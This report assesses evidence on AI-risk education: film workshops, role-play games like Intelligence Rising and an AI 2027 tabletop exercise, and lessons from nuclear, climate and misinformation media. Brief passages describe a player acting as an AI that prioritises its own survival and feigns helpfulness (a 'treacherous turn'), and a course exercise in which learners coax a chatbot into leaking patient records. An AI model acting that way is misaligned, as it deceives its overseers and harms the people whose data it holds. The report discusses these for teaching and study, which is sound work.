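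In the first session, the students wanted people their age to understand whether AI could "take over the world". By the end, many of them thought better of AI, particularly because they thought it had limited ability to become sentient or take over, and all four were positive about using AI tools in future. The Egyptian nursing students described earlier also had more favourable attitudes to AI after their orientation sessions.

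So taking part doesn't by itself make people more concerned. A hands-on course about today's tools can reassure them, while a film about human-level AI can make the technology seem more momentous.

### A trial of film, votes, talk and host

*AI Basics* combines a film, voting, discussion and a host. To find out what each one contributes, researchers could randomly assign people to five groups:

| Group | What people do | What the comparison with the row above measures |
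|---|---|---|
| Other film | Watch a film about coral reefs alone | |
| Plain film | Watch *AI Basics* alone, without stops | The film |
| Interactive film | Watch it alone and vote at each stop | Voting |
| Group without a host | Watch and vote together, then discuss with written instructions | Discussion and company |
| Full workshop | Do the same with a host | The host |

Suppose the average knowledge score, out of 8, rises by 0.2 points after the reef film, 1.2 after the plain film, 1.3 after the interactive film, 1.9 in the group without a host and 2.0 in the full workshop. Group discussion would then add 0.6 points, while voting and the host would add only 0.1 each. An organiser could then send people discussion questions instead of paying for a host.

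Such a trial could use the 42-minute interactive version of the film, which The Inclusive AI Project already offers online for people to play by themselves. The researchers would need to edit out the stops to make the plain version. They would also need to account for time, because people in a two-hour workshop spend over an hour longer on the subject than people who only watch, and an apparent benefit of discussion might come only from that extra time. Those watching alone could spend the remaining time reading the fact sheet and writing their own answers to the discussion questions.

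Several people should host the sessions. If Percy ran them all, the trial would measure the effect of an award-winning director who knows the film by heart, whereas a school or library would want to know what an ordinary teacher can do with it. If the final questionnaire repeats Percy's question about importance, it should add an option for people who think AI matters less than the Internet, since the current question doesn't have one.

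The full trial would need nearly 1,400 people and about 40 sessions, on the assumptions used earlier for detecting a 5-point difference in risk estimates. Each of the three groups who watch alone would need about 200 people. The two groups who meet in sessions of 20 would need about 390 each, because participants influence one another. Schools could help by letting researchers assign whole classes at random, as Nord, Svensson and colleagues (2016) did in *Effect of mobile application-based versus DVD-based CPR training*.

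A sensible first trial would compare only the plain film with the full workshop, which would require about 590 people and 20 sessions. If the workshop did no better on knowledge or attitudes, there would be little reason to test voting, discussion and hosting separately. If it did much better, the larger trial would be worth paying for, since a video can reach another thousand people at almost no extra cost, while each additional workshop for 20 people needs a host and an evening.

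## What do role-play simulations and games teach?

Players in a role-play simulation decide what a government or company does about AI and then deal with the results for a few hours, whereas participants in a film workshop give their opinions about it. Organisers say players learn how hard it is for rivals to cooperate, but their published accounts are based on facilitators' impressions. Researchers have properly tested games on other subjects, with mixed results.

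### Two actions a turn, some of them secret

Researchers at Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State universities have been developing the game *Intelligence Rising* since 2018. According to the *Intelligence Rising* web page of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a session usually has 4 to 12 players and takes about four hours. Players typically form four teams, representing the US and Chinese governments and a large technology company from each country. A round represents two years, and a game often covers 10 to 14 years.

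*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes a game played in rounds. In each round, the teams negotiate, and then each chooses up to two policy actions, which can be anything the players think of. Each team also decides what AI research to do, using a chart that shows which advances make others possible. Teams commit without knowing what the others have chosen, and can keep their actions or research secret. The facilitator then works out all the results together, using dice, personal judgement and each team's scores for money, diplomatic influence, military strength and cyber power, and tells the players what has happened to the world.

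For example, the team playing Microsoft may sign a treaty promising to finish its safety research before building more capable AI, then keep building in secret. The Chinese team may use one of its two actions to hack Microsoft and find out. Whether the hack works depends on the teams' cyber scores and the dice. If it does, the Chinese players discover that their treaty was worthless, perhaps with only one round left. They learn why a treaty needs inspections without anybody having to explain it.

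Under the game's rules, new AI products create problems such as disinformation, which lower a global stability score unless somebody deals with them. The score starts at 7 out of 10 and may fall to 2 or 3 by the fourth round. A team that builds the most advanced kind of AI in the game usually has to roll dice to find out whether the system is safe. The session ends with a summary.

### Someone has to play the AI

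One participant plays the AI in the tabletop exercise of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, describes playing that role in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. About a dozen people took part, including players in the roles of US president and chief of staff. Each 30-minute round represented a few months, and the AI became more capable every round.

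Adler began by rolling dice to determine what his character valued. The dice gave him an AI that would put its own survival before the good of humanity, though it was not evil. A player with that aim has a reason to seem helpful at first, as in the "treacherous turn" from *Writing Doom*. Adler acknowledges that he is not a superintelligence and that his plans were probably worse than a real one's.

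*AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, a session notice from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, lists China, the press and public, and an AI company's safety team among the roles. Participants should act as their characters realistically would, given what those characters know and want. The facilitator, called "Reality", plays the rest of the world and rolls dice when an outcome is truly uncertain. If the president orders a company to stop training its model, the facilitator may have to decide within a minute whether the company obeys, whether a court steps in and what the newspapers report.

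### Who plays, and what has anyone recorded?

Few players so far have been members of the general public. Gruetzemacher and two other facilitators ran 43 games of *Intelligence Rising* between September 2020 and July 2024. Five were at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI risk. Most of the others were for university courses, student groups, think tanks, training courses and AI companies. In at least 25 of the games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. The AI Futures Project has run its exercise for more than 200 people, including experts and policymakers, according to a page from SHRM, an American association for human resources staff.

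Officials are sometimes closer to a non-technical audience. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials. The officials played cabinet ministers during a wave of cyber-attacks. Criminals were carrying out the attacks with FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the ministers' government had funded, so acting against its developer meant admitting a mistake. This exercise was about misuse, while the other two are mostly about races and loss of control.

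None of these accounts includes a test of what players learned. The facilitators of *Intelligence Rising* filled in a form after 17 of the 43 games, but it recorded events in the game, such as treaties, attacks and spying. They later pooled their recollections and thought that players had become humbler about planning and paid more attention to cybersecurity and computing power, and that some had changed their beliefs a great deal. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say these are impressions from talking to players during and just after games.

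They also noticed that players usually worried first about privacy, disinformation and bias, and later about catastrophic risks. This is poor evidence of learning, because the AI in the game becomes more powerful every round. Players in the last round have to deal with a catastrophe whether or not they believe a real one is likely.

Better evidence may come from surveys. CSER says players answer questions before and after a session, and in 2025 Gruetzemacher and colleagues promised a separate publication based on surveys and interviews. For the AI Futures exercise, *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame* mentions positive reviews but gives no figures. Researchers could easily test what players learn, for instance by asking them to explain why an agreement to slow down might collapse even if every party would prefer it to hold.

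The AI Futures Project hopes that millions of people will eventually play an online version, with language models taking the other roles. That would lower the cost per player, since a facilitator can serve only a dozen people in an afternoon. But the makers of *Intelligence Rising* already have an online version and find it less engaging. Gruetzemacher told Axios that online players tend to lose interest or answer their emails.

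### Alone at a browser

In *Universal Paperclips*, a free browser game that Frank Lantz released in 2017, the player is an AI that makes paperclips. At first, each click makes one clip. The player sells clips, buys machines and earns the trust of the human owners, which gives the AI more memory and processors. It can earn more trust by curing cancer and male baldness. Once it has enough trust, it releases drones that hypnotise humanity, then turns the Earth and finally the universe into paperclips.

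Lantz based the game on a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about a machine with a harmless goal and no reason to stop. Players experience the idea themselves, because they want the number of clips to go up and may hardly notice that people have disappeared from the story. That probably makes the argument more memorable than a lecture would. But like Robert Miles's tea-making robot, the AI in the game starts with a single fixed goal, so the game cannot show whether training would ever produce an AI with such a goal. Nobody appears to have published a trial of what players of *Universal Paperclips* learn.

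*AI User*, a web-based course from Carnegie Mellon University, lets people try out simplified AI systems without programming. In one activity, learners try to talk a simulated medical chatbot into revealing confidential patient information. Those who succeed learn that ordinary language can be enough to get round a chatbot's instructions. Other activities use AI to count wild animals and to support housing decisions.

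In *I Like That You Have to Poke Around*, Warrier, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) asked 15 American community college instructors to try parts of the course and discuss them. The instructors liked having to explore, and some swapped tips on tricking the chatbot. However, only people interested in adopting the course could take part, and most taught computing. Their approval is a good sign that the activities work in a classroom, but the study did not test any learners.

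Makers of such exercises sometimes claim much more. *Rehearsing the future*, which presents a free single-player crisis exercise about election misinformation, says that tabletop exercises develop a kind of muscle memory. Playing through one story once seems unlikely to do that.

### A climate negotiation with a model behind it

World Climate, a role-play simulation about climate change, resembles *Intelligence Rising* closely enough to be a useful comparison. Participants play delegates to United Nations climate talks and negotiate over cuts in emissions. The facilitator enters their pledges into a computer model called C-ROADS, which calculates how much the world would warm. If the pledges fall short, the delegates negotiate again.

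Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues (2018), in *Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action*, surveyed about 2,000 participants in eight countries before and after a climate role-play simulation. Afterwards, participants knew more about climate change, felt more urgency and hope, and were keener to learn more and to act. The gains were about as large among Americans who oppose government regulation of markets, a group that tends to be sceptical about climate change.

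The study had no comparison group, and some of the researchers work for Climate Interactive, the organisation behind the exercise. Some of the increase in urgency may therefore reflect participants giving the answers they thought the host wanted. The gain in knowledge is more convincing, because participants who want to please the host still have to know the right answers. They may have learned something from answering the first questionnaire, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

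People whose sense of urgency rose more also tended to report a larger rise in their intention to act, but gains in knowledge were not linked to intention in this way. Rooney-Varga and colleagues take this as a sign that information alone does not motivate people. They may be right, but participants could also have reported more urgency and more intention to act because they wanted to please the host, as could have happened at the Harvard event.

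World Climate calculates its results with C-ROADS, which scientists can check against larger climate models and past temperatures, so a delegate who doubts a result can ask where it came from. No simulation about AI can currently offer this. In *Intelligence Rising*, for example, a dice roll and the facilitator's judgement determine whether a team's AI turns out to be unsafe.

### Spotting fakes or doubting everything

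*Bad News*, a browser game about misinformation, has been tested far more rigorously than any game about AI. Players take the role of a fake news creator and learn six techniques over six levels, such as using emotional language and impersonating experts. *Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19* explains the theory behind the game, which is that handling a weakened dose of manipulation should make people resistant to the real thing, as a vaccine does with a disease.

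*Good News about Bad News* (Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden, 2020) added the comparison group that an early study of the game *Bad News* had lacked. In the new study, 196 people judged 18 fake headlines before and after playing either *Bad News* or an unrelated game. The *Bad News* players improved more at spotting manipulation and became more confident in their judgements.

It is less clear how long the effect lasts. In three experiments that Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues published in 2021, players whom the researchers tested regularly still rated fake headlines as less reliable three months after playing. Without those tests, the effect was no longer detectable after two months. The repeated tests may have worked as reminders, which ordinary players would not get.

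A more serious problem concerns true headlines. Suppose players rate how reliable various headlines are on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Average rating | Before the game | After the game | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| False headlines | 40 | 30 | −10 |
| True headlines | 60 | 52 | −8 |
| Gap between them | 20 | 22 | +2 |

A researcher who asks only about the false headlines will count the 10-point drop in trust as a success. But trust in true headlines also fell by 8 points, so the players' ability to tell true from false improved by only 2. The loss of trust in true headlines matters more outside the laboratory, where most headlines are true. For someone who sees nine true headlines for every false one, the game removes 72 points of trust from true headlines for every 10 it removes from false ones.

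In 2023 Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed five earlier studies of *Bad News* and a similar game, *Go Viral!*. Their method distinguishes between general suspicion and the ability to tell true headlines from false ones. It measures roughly how often a person rates a randomly chosen true headline above a randomly chosen false one, so lowering every rating by the same amount doesn't change the result. When the true and false headlines were comparable, the games did not improve players' ability to tell them apart, but players became more inclined to call everything false.

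New experiments have mostly found that the Bad News game does little or nothing to help players tell true news from false. In *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023), four teams of psychology students repeated the test by Basol and colleagues with more true tweets. All four found that players believed false tweets less, as in the original test. Players also believed true tweets less, by the same or almost the same amount. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) found no evidence that players got better at telling true Indian headlines from false ones.

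The best evidence against the sceptics comes from *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation*, an experiment in which players rated false headlines as less credible, while their average rating of real ones did not change. But players saw one set of headlines before the game and another after it, and their ratings of real headlines fell when the sets came in one order and rose when they came in the other. One set was evidently more believable from the start. The choice of headlines can therefore affect the result as much as the game does, and on balance the sceptics have the stronger case.

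A simulation about AI could have the same side effect. Players who watch companies sign safety pledges and secretly break them may come to distrust every safety claim, including accurate ones. An evaluator could test for this by showing players pairs of company statements, one backed by independent tests and one unsupported, and checking whether they get better at telling the two apart or just trust both less.

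### When the rules write the ending

According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), years of *Intelligence Rising* games validate "growing alarm" that runaway competition will lead companies to adopt unsafe technology. But a game can't validate an assumption that its designers built into it. The main hazard of teaching with simulations is that players may remember a built-in outcome as evidence because they feel it happened to them.

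Several findings from *Intelligence Rising* follow at least partly from its rules, so the games cannot confirm that they are true of the real world, though they may be. The designers made AI progress faster than they themselves expected, so that players would conclude it might be faster than they had thought. They also built the game so that companies race ahead and cause problems unless governments act early, and they report that governments in most games act too late. The rules give the United States an election every two rounds, decided partly by dice, and make it harder for the American government than for the Chinese one to nationalise a company. Gruetzemacher and colleagues find that American politics is disruptive and that nationalisation works better in China.

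The rule for the ending has an even larger effect. If several teams deploy the most advanced AI in the final round, each team rolls separately to determine whether its system is safe, and the story ends badly if any system is unsafe. The table compares this rule with one in which a single safe system can protect the world from the unsafe ones, assuming each system has a 70% chance of being safe (an invented figure).

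| Teams that deploy | Chance of a good ending if every system must be safe | Chance if one safe system is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 49% | 91% |
| 3 | 34% | 97% |

Racing looks reckless under the first rule and like a sensible precaution under the second, although the players' decisions and the safety of each system are the same in both columns. Nobody knows which rule is closer to the truth. A player who attends one session sees only one ending and can't tell how much the rule contributed to it.

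Some findings do come from the players. The facilitators gave teams an explicit choice to delay deployment in almost all games, and no team delayed because of imminent safety concerns, although many players knew a lot about AI safety. This is more interesting than the finding about slow governments, but it is weak evidence about real executives, because the players were trying to win a game, had little time left and knew that no lives were at stake.

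*AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, and the AI Futures exercise that Adler attended then took its pace of AI progress from *AI 2027*, so the session gave participants little independent evidence for the scenario. The European officials' script also partly shaped their advice. It gave them no trustworthy way of assessing FlowGPT, and they concluded that governments need to be able to assess AI models independently. That advice is sensible, but the script made them very likely to reach it.

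Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the same people designed, ran and wrote about *Intelligence Rising*, and that this pushed the game's stories in particular directions. They describe it as mainly a teaching tool and say they never intended to convince players that its pace of progress was accurate, but add that the pace has turned out to be closer to reality than they expected. That is a fair reply on the speed of progress up to 2024, but it does not support the rules for the final rounds, which concern systems that did not exist.

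Another reply is to vary the rules. *Intelligence Rising*'s designers have produced several versions of the game, added a chart of policy options in 2023 and invited other teams to build their own simulations so that everyone can compare results. In the AI Futures exercise, dice rolls can change the AI's values from game to game, and the Montréal session's scenario began in January 2028 with an AI about as good as a company's best engineers. Such variety helps facilitators who run dozens of games more than it helps players, who usually attend one. A teacher with two groups could get round this by giving one fast AI progress and the other slow, then letting them compare endings.

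The closing discussion, or debriefing, is the easiest remedy. The facilitator can explain which parts of the ending came from the players, which from the dice and which from the rules. It takes a minute to roll the dice again, or to work out how the same decisions would have ended under the other safety rule. The facilitator can then ask the players to write down why their world ended as it did. Players who mention the broken treaty and the safety rule have understood the game. If any write that AI is bound to end in disaster, they have mistaken the rules for evidence, and the facilitator can point this out before the session ends.

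## Do the effects of a film last, and do they lead to action?

None of the studies of AI-risk videos, articles and events described so far followed up with the audience weeks later, so they cannot show how long the effects last. The best comparison is with studies of films about nuclear war, climate change and meat. These suggest that people think more about the subject for a few weeks, and that a small number take action but many more say they will.

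### *The Day After* and public opinion

On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a drama in which a nuclear war devastates Lawrence, Kansas. *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) puts the audience at over 80 million, while GBH's *Forty years after The Day After* (2023) cites an estimate of more than 100 million. Trippenbach and colleagues say the film affected both public opinion and policy on nuclear weapons.

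Surveys from the time give little support to the claim about opinion. Researchers telephoned 510 people across the country on the evening of the broadcast, before it began, and 418 after it ended. Adams (1984), in *Before and After "The Day After"*, reports that support for a mutual freeze, in which both superpowers would stop adding to their nuclear weapons, did not change. Opposition to disarming alone also stayed the same, as did views on how likely and how terrible a nuclear war would be.

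Because the two sets of interviews were only hours apart, other news had almost no time to affect the answers. But with samples of this size, chance alone can shift a percentage by 5 or 6 points, so the survey could have missed a small effect. Publicity for the film had also begun weeks before the first interviews, and the comparison would not capture any effect it had.

One answer did change. Before the broadcast, 47% of respondents refused to choose whether Ronald Reagan or his rival Walter Mondale was more likely to preside over a nuclear war, and afterwards 58% refused. Crossen and colleagues call this a "rally-round-the-flag" effect that helped Reagan, then president. Few people had expected a film about the horror of nuclear war to help him.

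Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed dozens of studies of the film. More than a dozen reports found no effect on which nuclear policies people preferred. Researchers surveyed school and college classes, towns and the whole country, anywhere from minutes to months after the broadcast. Support for a mutual freeze had little room to grow, since 77% of Americans already favoured one. The film also didn't discuss policy.

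The film did make people more pessimistic about food supplies, medical care and their own chances of survival after a war, and about whether the country could rebuild. Young people and those with little political experience were especially likely to say they had learned a lot.

People also spent more time thinking about nuclear war, but this effect faded after several weeks. It appeared in both viewers and non-viewers, so Fiske attributes it more to the media coverage than to the film.

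### When people who missed the film change too

Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, questioned people in their homes two weeks before the film's broadcast and again afterwards. They argue that pollsters missed much of the film's impact by asking mainly about government policy. People's feelings about nuclear war, their expectations of surviving one and their intentions to act all changed, often as much among non-viewers as among viewers.

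People who didn't watch the film could hardly avoid the subject. The National Education Association issued its first-ever advisory to parents, urging them not to let children watch the film alone, according to Powell's University of Chicago thesis.

This makes non-viewers a poor comparison group. Suppose the share of people who intend to campaign against nuclear weapons rises by 9 percentage points among viewers and 6 among non-viewers. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives an estimated effect of 3 points. But if the controversy about the film changed the non-viewers' intentions, the film and its publicity together may have raised the share among viewers by as much as 9 points. A school deciding whether to show the film should use the 3-point estimate. A donor deciding whether to fund a film and a publicity campaign would also want to know about the 9-point rise, although other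 news may account for some of it.

Schofield and Pavelchak describe the reactions as depressive. After the broadcast, people felt less able to help prevent a war and had less desire to survive one. But they were more likely to say they intended to do something about it, especially if they had watched the film.

The loss of confidence is uncertain, because Fiske's review found essentially no effect on whether people thought they could influence such matters. Other events may also have contributed to it, such as the Soviet Union walking out of arms talks in Geneva three days after the broadcast.

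The rise in intentions counts against a common worry that frightening films discourage people from acting. In *When Imagination Defies Television*, Steyaert (1985) predicted that viewers would be less inclined to act because the film aroused fear without offering a clear way to remove the threat. The study questioned 63 students before and after the film and found that viewers felt more negative about nuclear weapons afterwards. Its summary does not report the predicted fall in intentions.

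People did less than they had intended. Crossen and colleagues looked at messages to the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services and antinuclear groups, and found no sign of a new mass movement. According to Fiske, some viewers rang an antinuclear telephone number given on television or contacted groups such as Physicians for Social Responsibility, mostly to ask for information.

### Did it change Reagan's mind?

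The claim that the film changed policy rests largely on its effect on Reagan, who watched a tape of it at Camp David nearly six weeks before the broadcast. In his *Diary Entry* for 10 October 1983, he called the film very effective and wrote that it "left me greatly depressed". But he concluded that the United States had to do all it could "to have a deterrent" and make sure there was never a nuclear war, which was already his policy.

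Reagan's *Diary Entry* for 18 November 1983, two days before the broadcast, fits even less well with the idea that the film converted him. He called the film "anti-nuke" propaganda and planned to present it as a reason to "keep on doing what we're doing". His secretary of state, George Shultz, was to appear on ABC straight after it. Reagan also described the Soviets as "paranoid about being attacked", said he and Shultz had discussed new channels to them, and called a military briefing on the plan for a nuclear war a most sobering experience.

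Reagan became more conciliatory towards Moscow from that autumn, particularly after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985. An academic interviewed for The Open University's *The Day After 40 years on* regards the film as one of several influences on this change and doubts that it decided the course of the Cold War. The diary supports this view. The film clearly affected Reagan's mood and may have strengthened his wish to avoid war, but the briefing and his new understanding of Soviet fears could have done the same.

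On Abramovitch's measure of viewer-minutes, the US president alone would be an extremely valuable audience. President Reagan watched *The Day After* and took it as an argument for a strong deterrent, so a supporter of a nuclear freeze might have given the film a negative score for its message. Influential viewers, like other people, interpret a film according to what they already believe.

### A documentary and 182 purchases

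In *An Inconvenient Truth*, which opened across the United States in June 2006, former vice-president Al Gore sets out the evidence for climate change and urges people to act. Nolan (2010), in *"An Inconvenient Truth" Increases Knowledge, Concern, and Willingness to Reduce Greenhouse Gases*, studied one sample of cinema-goers and one of students. After watching, people knew more, were more concerned and were more willing to cut their emissions. But a follow-up survey a month later showed that this willingness did not necessarily lead to action, according to The Conversation's *Ten years on how Al Gore's An Inconvenient Truth made its mark*.

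*The Al Gore Effect* (Jacobsen, 2011) used sales records, which avo ​ids relying on people to report their own behaviour accurately. It drew on a list of the 1,389 American postal areas where the film was shown and data on 12,902 carbon offsets sold by the non-profit Carbonfund between March 2006 and March 2008. People who buy offsets pay for projects that reduce carbon emissions, such as planting trees, to make up for their own emissions. The average purchase was about $103.

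Jacobsen compared areas within 10 miles of a showing with areas further away. In June and July 2006, purchases in the nearby areas rose by about 50% relative to the others. Purchases in the two groups followed similar trends before the film opened and after it had left cinemas. The effect appeared to be largest within five miles of a showing and to shrink with distance, as would be expected if the film caused it. After Jacobsen adjusted for differences in who lived in each area, the estimate was still around 40%.

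Few people bought offsets to begin with, so a 50% rise meant only a small number of extra purchases. The table shows his estimates of the extra purchases in those two months. The national figures assume that other sellers had the same percentage increase as Carbonfund.

| | Carbonfund, areas near a showing | All sellers, nationwide |
|---|---|---|
| Extra offsets | 182 | 7,280 |
| Extra money | $16,150 | $646,000 |
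| Carbon dioxide | 2,900 tons | 117,000 tons |

The national total is roughly what 5,500 American households emit in a year. The film took about $20 million at the box office in those two months, so if a ticket cost $6.50, about 3 million people saw it. On these rough figures, one viewer in 400 bought an offset because of the film.

### Did the effect wear off?

By October 2006, the fifth month, people in nearby areas were buying hardly any more offsets than they would have without the film. This doesn't show that earlier viewers had lost interest, because few people were still seeing the film in cinemas by then, and anyone who had bought an offset in June was covered for a year.

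A better test came a year later, when those offsets ran out. If the buyers had renewed them, purchases near the cinemas should have risen again in June and July 2007, but Jacobsen found little sign of this. The test could have missed some renewals. Total sales were growing, and if they had doubled, the same 182 purchases would have been a rise of only 25%. By the second summer, people who lived far from a showing could also have watched the film at home.

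Carbonfund sent its customers frequent emails, but none told them that their year was up. Some buyers may have forgotten to renew. Jacobsen suggests testing whether a reminder would make the effect of such campaigns last longer. If it did, the first purchase would be worth more than it seems.

The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who blamed human activity for global warming rose from 41% to 50% between June and July 2006, but the film's cinema audience was too small to explain the rise. Three million people were less than 2% of American adults, so even if the film had converted all of them, the national figure would have risen by less than 2 points. The film may have influenced other people through news coverage and conversation, as *The Day After* did, but Pew had no comparison group that could separate this from other causes.

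### The audience that buys a ticket

Jacobsen compared places because comparing viewers with non-viewers can mislead. *The Day After Tomorrow* is a 2004 Hollywood disaster film in which climate change brings on a new ice age within days. Anthony Leiserowitz surveyed American adults after its release and found that viewers were more concerned about climate change than non-viewers. Some of the viewers had probably been more concerned already, as with the science fiction viewers described earlier. Comparing places makes this less of a problem, because hardly anyone chooses where to live based on which documentaries the local cinema shows.

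A randomised trial avoids this problem. Maya Mathur and colleagues published three in 2021, all using a documentary that encourages people to eat less meat. It substantially increased viewers' intentions to cut down. The researchers asked people 12 days later what they had been eating, taking care not to prompt them towards the answer that would please. Viewers did not report eating less meat than the comparison group.

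An evaluator who had stopped after the question about intentions would have called this documentary a success, even with a randomised comparison group.

### From intention to action

Howell reports in *Lights, camera... action?* that the makers of the climate film *The Age of Stupid* wanted "to turn 250 million viewers into climate activists". Such campaigns seem to assume that people will act once they vividly see the consequences and feel responsible for them. Howell calls that assumption simplistic in a second paper on the film. In one widely used theory, people's intentions also depend on whether others around them would approve and whether they feel able to act.

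Fiske's comparison of activists with the rest of the public supports the same conclusion. Antinuclear activists held opinions similar to those of other Americans, but they thought about nuclear war far more often and believed that ordinary people could help prevent it. Survivalists, who stored food and built shelters, also tended to think a war was likely, but they believed they could survive it rather than prevent it. So fear alone does not determine what people do. A viewer who leaves a film convinced that disaster is inevitable has no reason to write to a politician.

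The evidence suggests that when a film tells people what to do next, it should be something easy that they can do at once. After *The Day After*, people telephoned a number they had seen on television. Siliconversations, the small YouTube channel described earlier, gave viewers a tool for emailing their representatives, and they sent one email for every 40 views. That is about ten times the rate at which viewers of *An Inconvenient Truth* bought offsets, but sending an email is free, and regular followers of a small channel may be unusually keen. The count also includes emails that people would have sent anyway.

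*An Inconvenient Truth* gave its audience less guidance. Its only specific suggestions appeared during the closing credits. Those Jacobsen lists include changing light bulbs, driving less and checking tyre pressure, but not buying offsets. A few determined viewers evidently bought offsets anyway. Others may have followed the film's suggestions, but Carbonfund's records would not show this.

None of these studies varied the next step while keeping the film the same, so they can't show how much the next step contributes. A streaming service could test this by showing half of its viewers a link to a petition straight after the film and the other half the same link a week later. If far fewer people in the second group signed, that would mean film-makers have only a few days to turn interest into action. It would also suggest that many of the early signatures came from a passing mood, which might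 matter less to a campaigner than to a teacher.

### How far does this apply to AI?

Trippenbach and colleagues give one reason why AI may be different, which is that there are no pictures of a world in which people have lost control of it. In 1983 people could relate a film about nuclear war to something real, because they had seen pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and many millions remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. The weather is even more familiar.

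This could make an AI film weaker, because viewers may dismiss something they have never seen. It could also make the film stronger. Fiske found that most Americans described nuclear war in abstract terms, such as total destruction, even after Hiroshima, and *The Day After* succeeded mainly in making that picture more concrete. A film about AI has more detail to supply, and viewers have less to check it against.

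Opinions about AI are also less settled than opinions about nuclear weapons were when *The Day After* appeared. Americans had been thinking about the bomb for nearly 40 years by then, and most already supported a freeze. Since many people have no firm view of AI, a film may change their attitudes more than the nuclear studies suggest. But the new attitudes may not last, because the next article or film could change them again. The nuclear studies are therefore a better guide to how quickly attention fades than to how much attitudes can change.

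Even attention might last longer for AI. In 1984 a person could go weeks without being reminded of nuclear missiles, but many people now use a chatbot at work every day and read about AI in the news. A viewer who has learned what a treacherous turn is may remember it whenever a chatbot seems too agreeable. But everyday use could also make the technology seem harmless. A follow-up survey should ask how often people use AI, to see whether a film's effects fade faster among frequent users.

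The publicity around *The Day After* made even people who did not watch it think about nuclear war, and no AI film is likely to get that kind of publicity. *The Day After* reached its audience in a single evening, when Americans had few channels to choose from, while the *AI 2027* video took about eight months to reach 10 million views worldwide. The video probably has not changed many people who never saw it, which makes it easier to find an unaffected comparison group.

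The largest difference between films about climate change and films about AI risk may be what viewers can do afterwards. Someone worried about the climate can buy an offset and be told how many tons of carbon it covers. No purchase reduces the risk of losing control of AI by a known amount, because that risk depends mainly on a few companies and governments, much as the risk of nuclear war does. Viewers can write to a representative, join a group or, in a few cases, change careers, but they will rarely find out whether it helped. Parents who watch a film about chatbots and children, however, can talk to their child the same evening.

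Evaluators need to measure an action that fits the film. If a film asks people to support a law, evaluators could reasonably count how many emails viewers have sent to politicians after a month, provided that a comparison group receives the same link for sending them. If it asks parents to set limits on a chatbot, evaluators could ask them a month later what limits they have set, and check some of the answers with the child.

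## Should a film show extinction or present-day harms?

Americans choosing between short written messages about AI find warnings about jobs and children more compelling than warnings about extinction. This finding is useful for writing slogans, but it may not apply to films, which have time to explain an unfamiliar risk. Nobody appears to have compared a film about extinction with an equally good one about present harms.

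### Why might extinction put people off?

Trippenbach and colleagues want the public to demand rules on AI, and they argue that talking about extinction is a poor way to achieve this. Their first reason is that people avoid reminders of their own death and, when they can't, become defensive and cling to what they already believe.

People also underestimate exponential growth. Suppose an AI system can do tasks that take a person one hour, and this task length doubles every six months. After three years it will be 64 hours, but someone who expects it to grow by an hour every six months will guess seven. Trippenbach and colleagues think this is why scenarios such as *AI 2027* feel unrealistic to many people. A film can correct this mistake with a simple chart, though viewers may still doubt that the doubling will continue.

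Their third reason is that people engage more with information that relates to their own lives. A parent can easily imagine a child confiding in a chatbot, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

All three reasons come from research on other subjects, and Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no experimental evidence that they apply to AI. Some of their own evidence also fits poorly with the idea that people avoid thinking about death. The jump in searches for "AI regulation" coincided with news of a teenager's suicide, and in their message test, messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about extinction.

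Some experimental evidence supports the idea that people respond to what affects them personally. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which people wrote a story about their own lives with help from an AI system. In one, with 1,007 participants, the story was about waiting 14 months for a medical specialist because of cuts to training grants. In the other, with 894, it was about a cyber-attack on satellites that disrupted daily life. Comparison groups read a story by an expert or used the system to write about something unrelated.

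Both risks felt closer to participants who wrote about themselves than to those who read the expert's story, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. The effect on policy attitudes was less consistent. Support for protecting satellites was 0.54 standard deviations higher among the writers than the readers, but support for science funding was only 0.16 higher, and it was not clearly higher than among participants who wrote about something unrelated. The researchers changed the attitude questions between the experiments, which may explain part of the difference.

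These results suggest that film-makers can make a distant risk feel personal, as *The AI Doc* tries to do with Roher's unborn child. They do not have to switch to a risk that is already familiar. But viewers who feel closer to a risk may not change their minds about what governments should do.

### Choosing the best and worst of four

In October 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans to find out which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Three messages covered each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages chosen at random.

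This is called best–worst scaling, or MaxDiff. Suppose 100 people see the same four messages and choose as follows:

| Message about | Most compelling | Least compelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 40 | 10 | +30 |
| Children | 35 | 15 | +20 |
| Weapons | 15 | 30 | −15 |
| Extinction | 10 | 45 | −35 |

The simplest score for a message is the number of people who chose it as best minus the number who chose it as worst. This method prevents people from calling every message "very compelling", as they often do on ordinary rating scales. It also produces a lot of data. In the real test, each person saw each message about three times on average, so each message appeared roughly 3,500 times.

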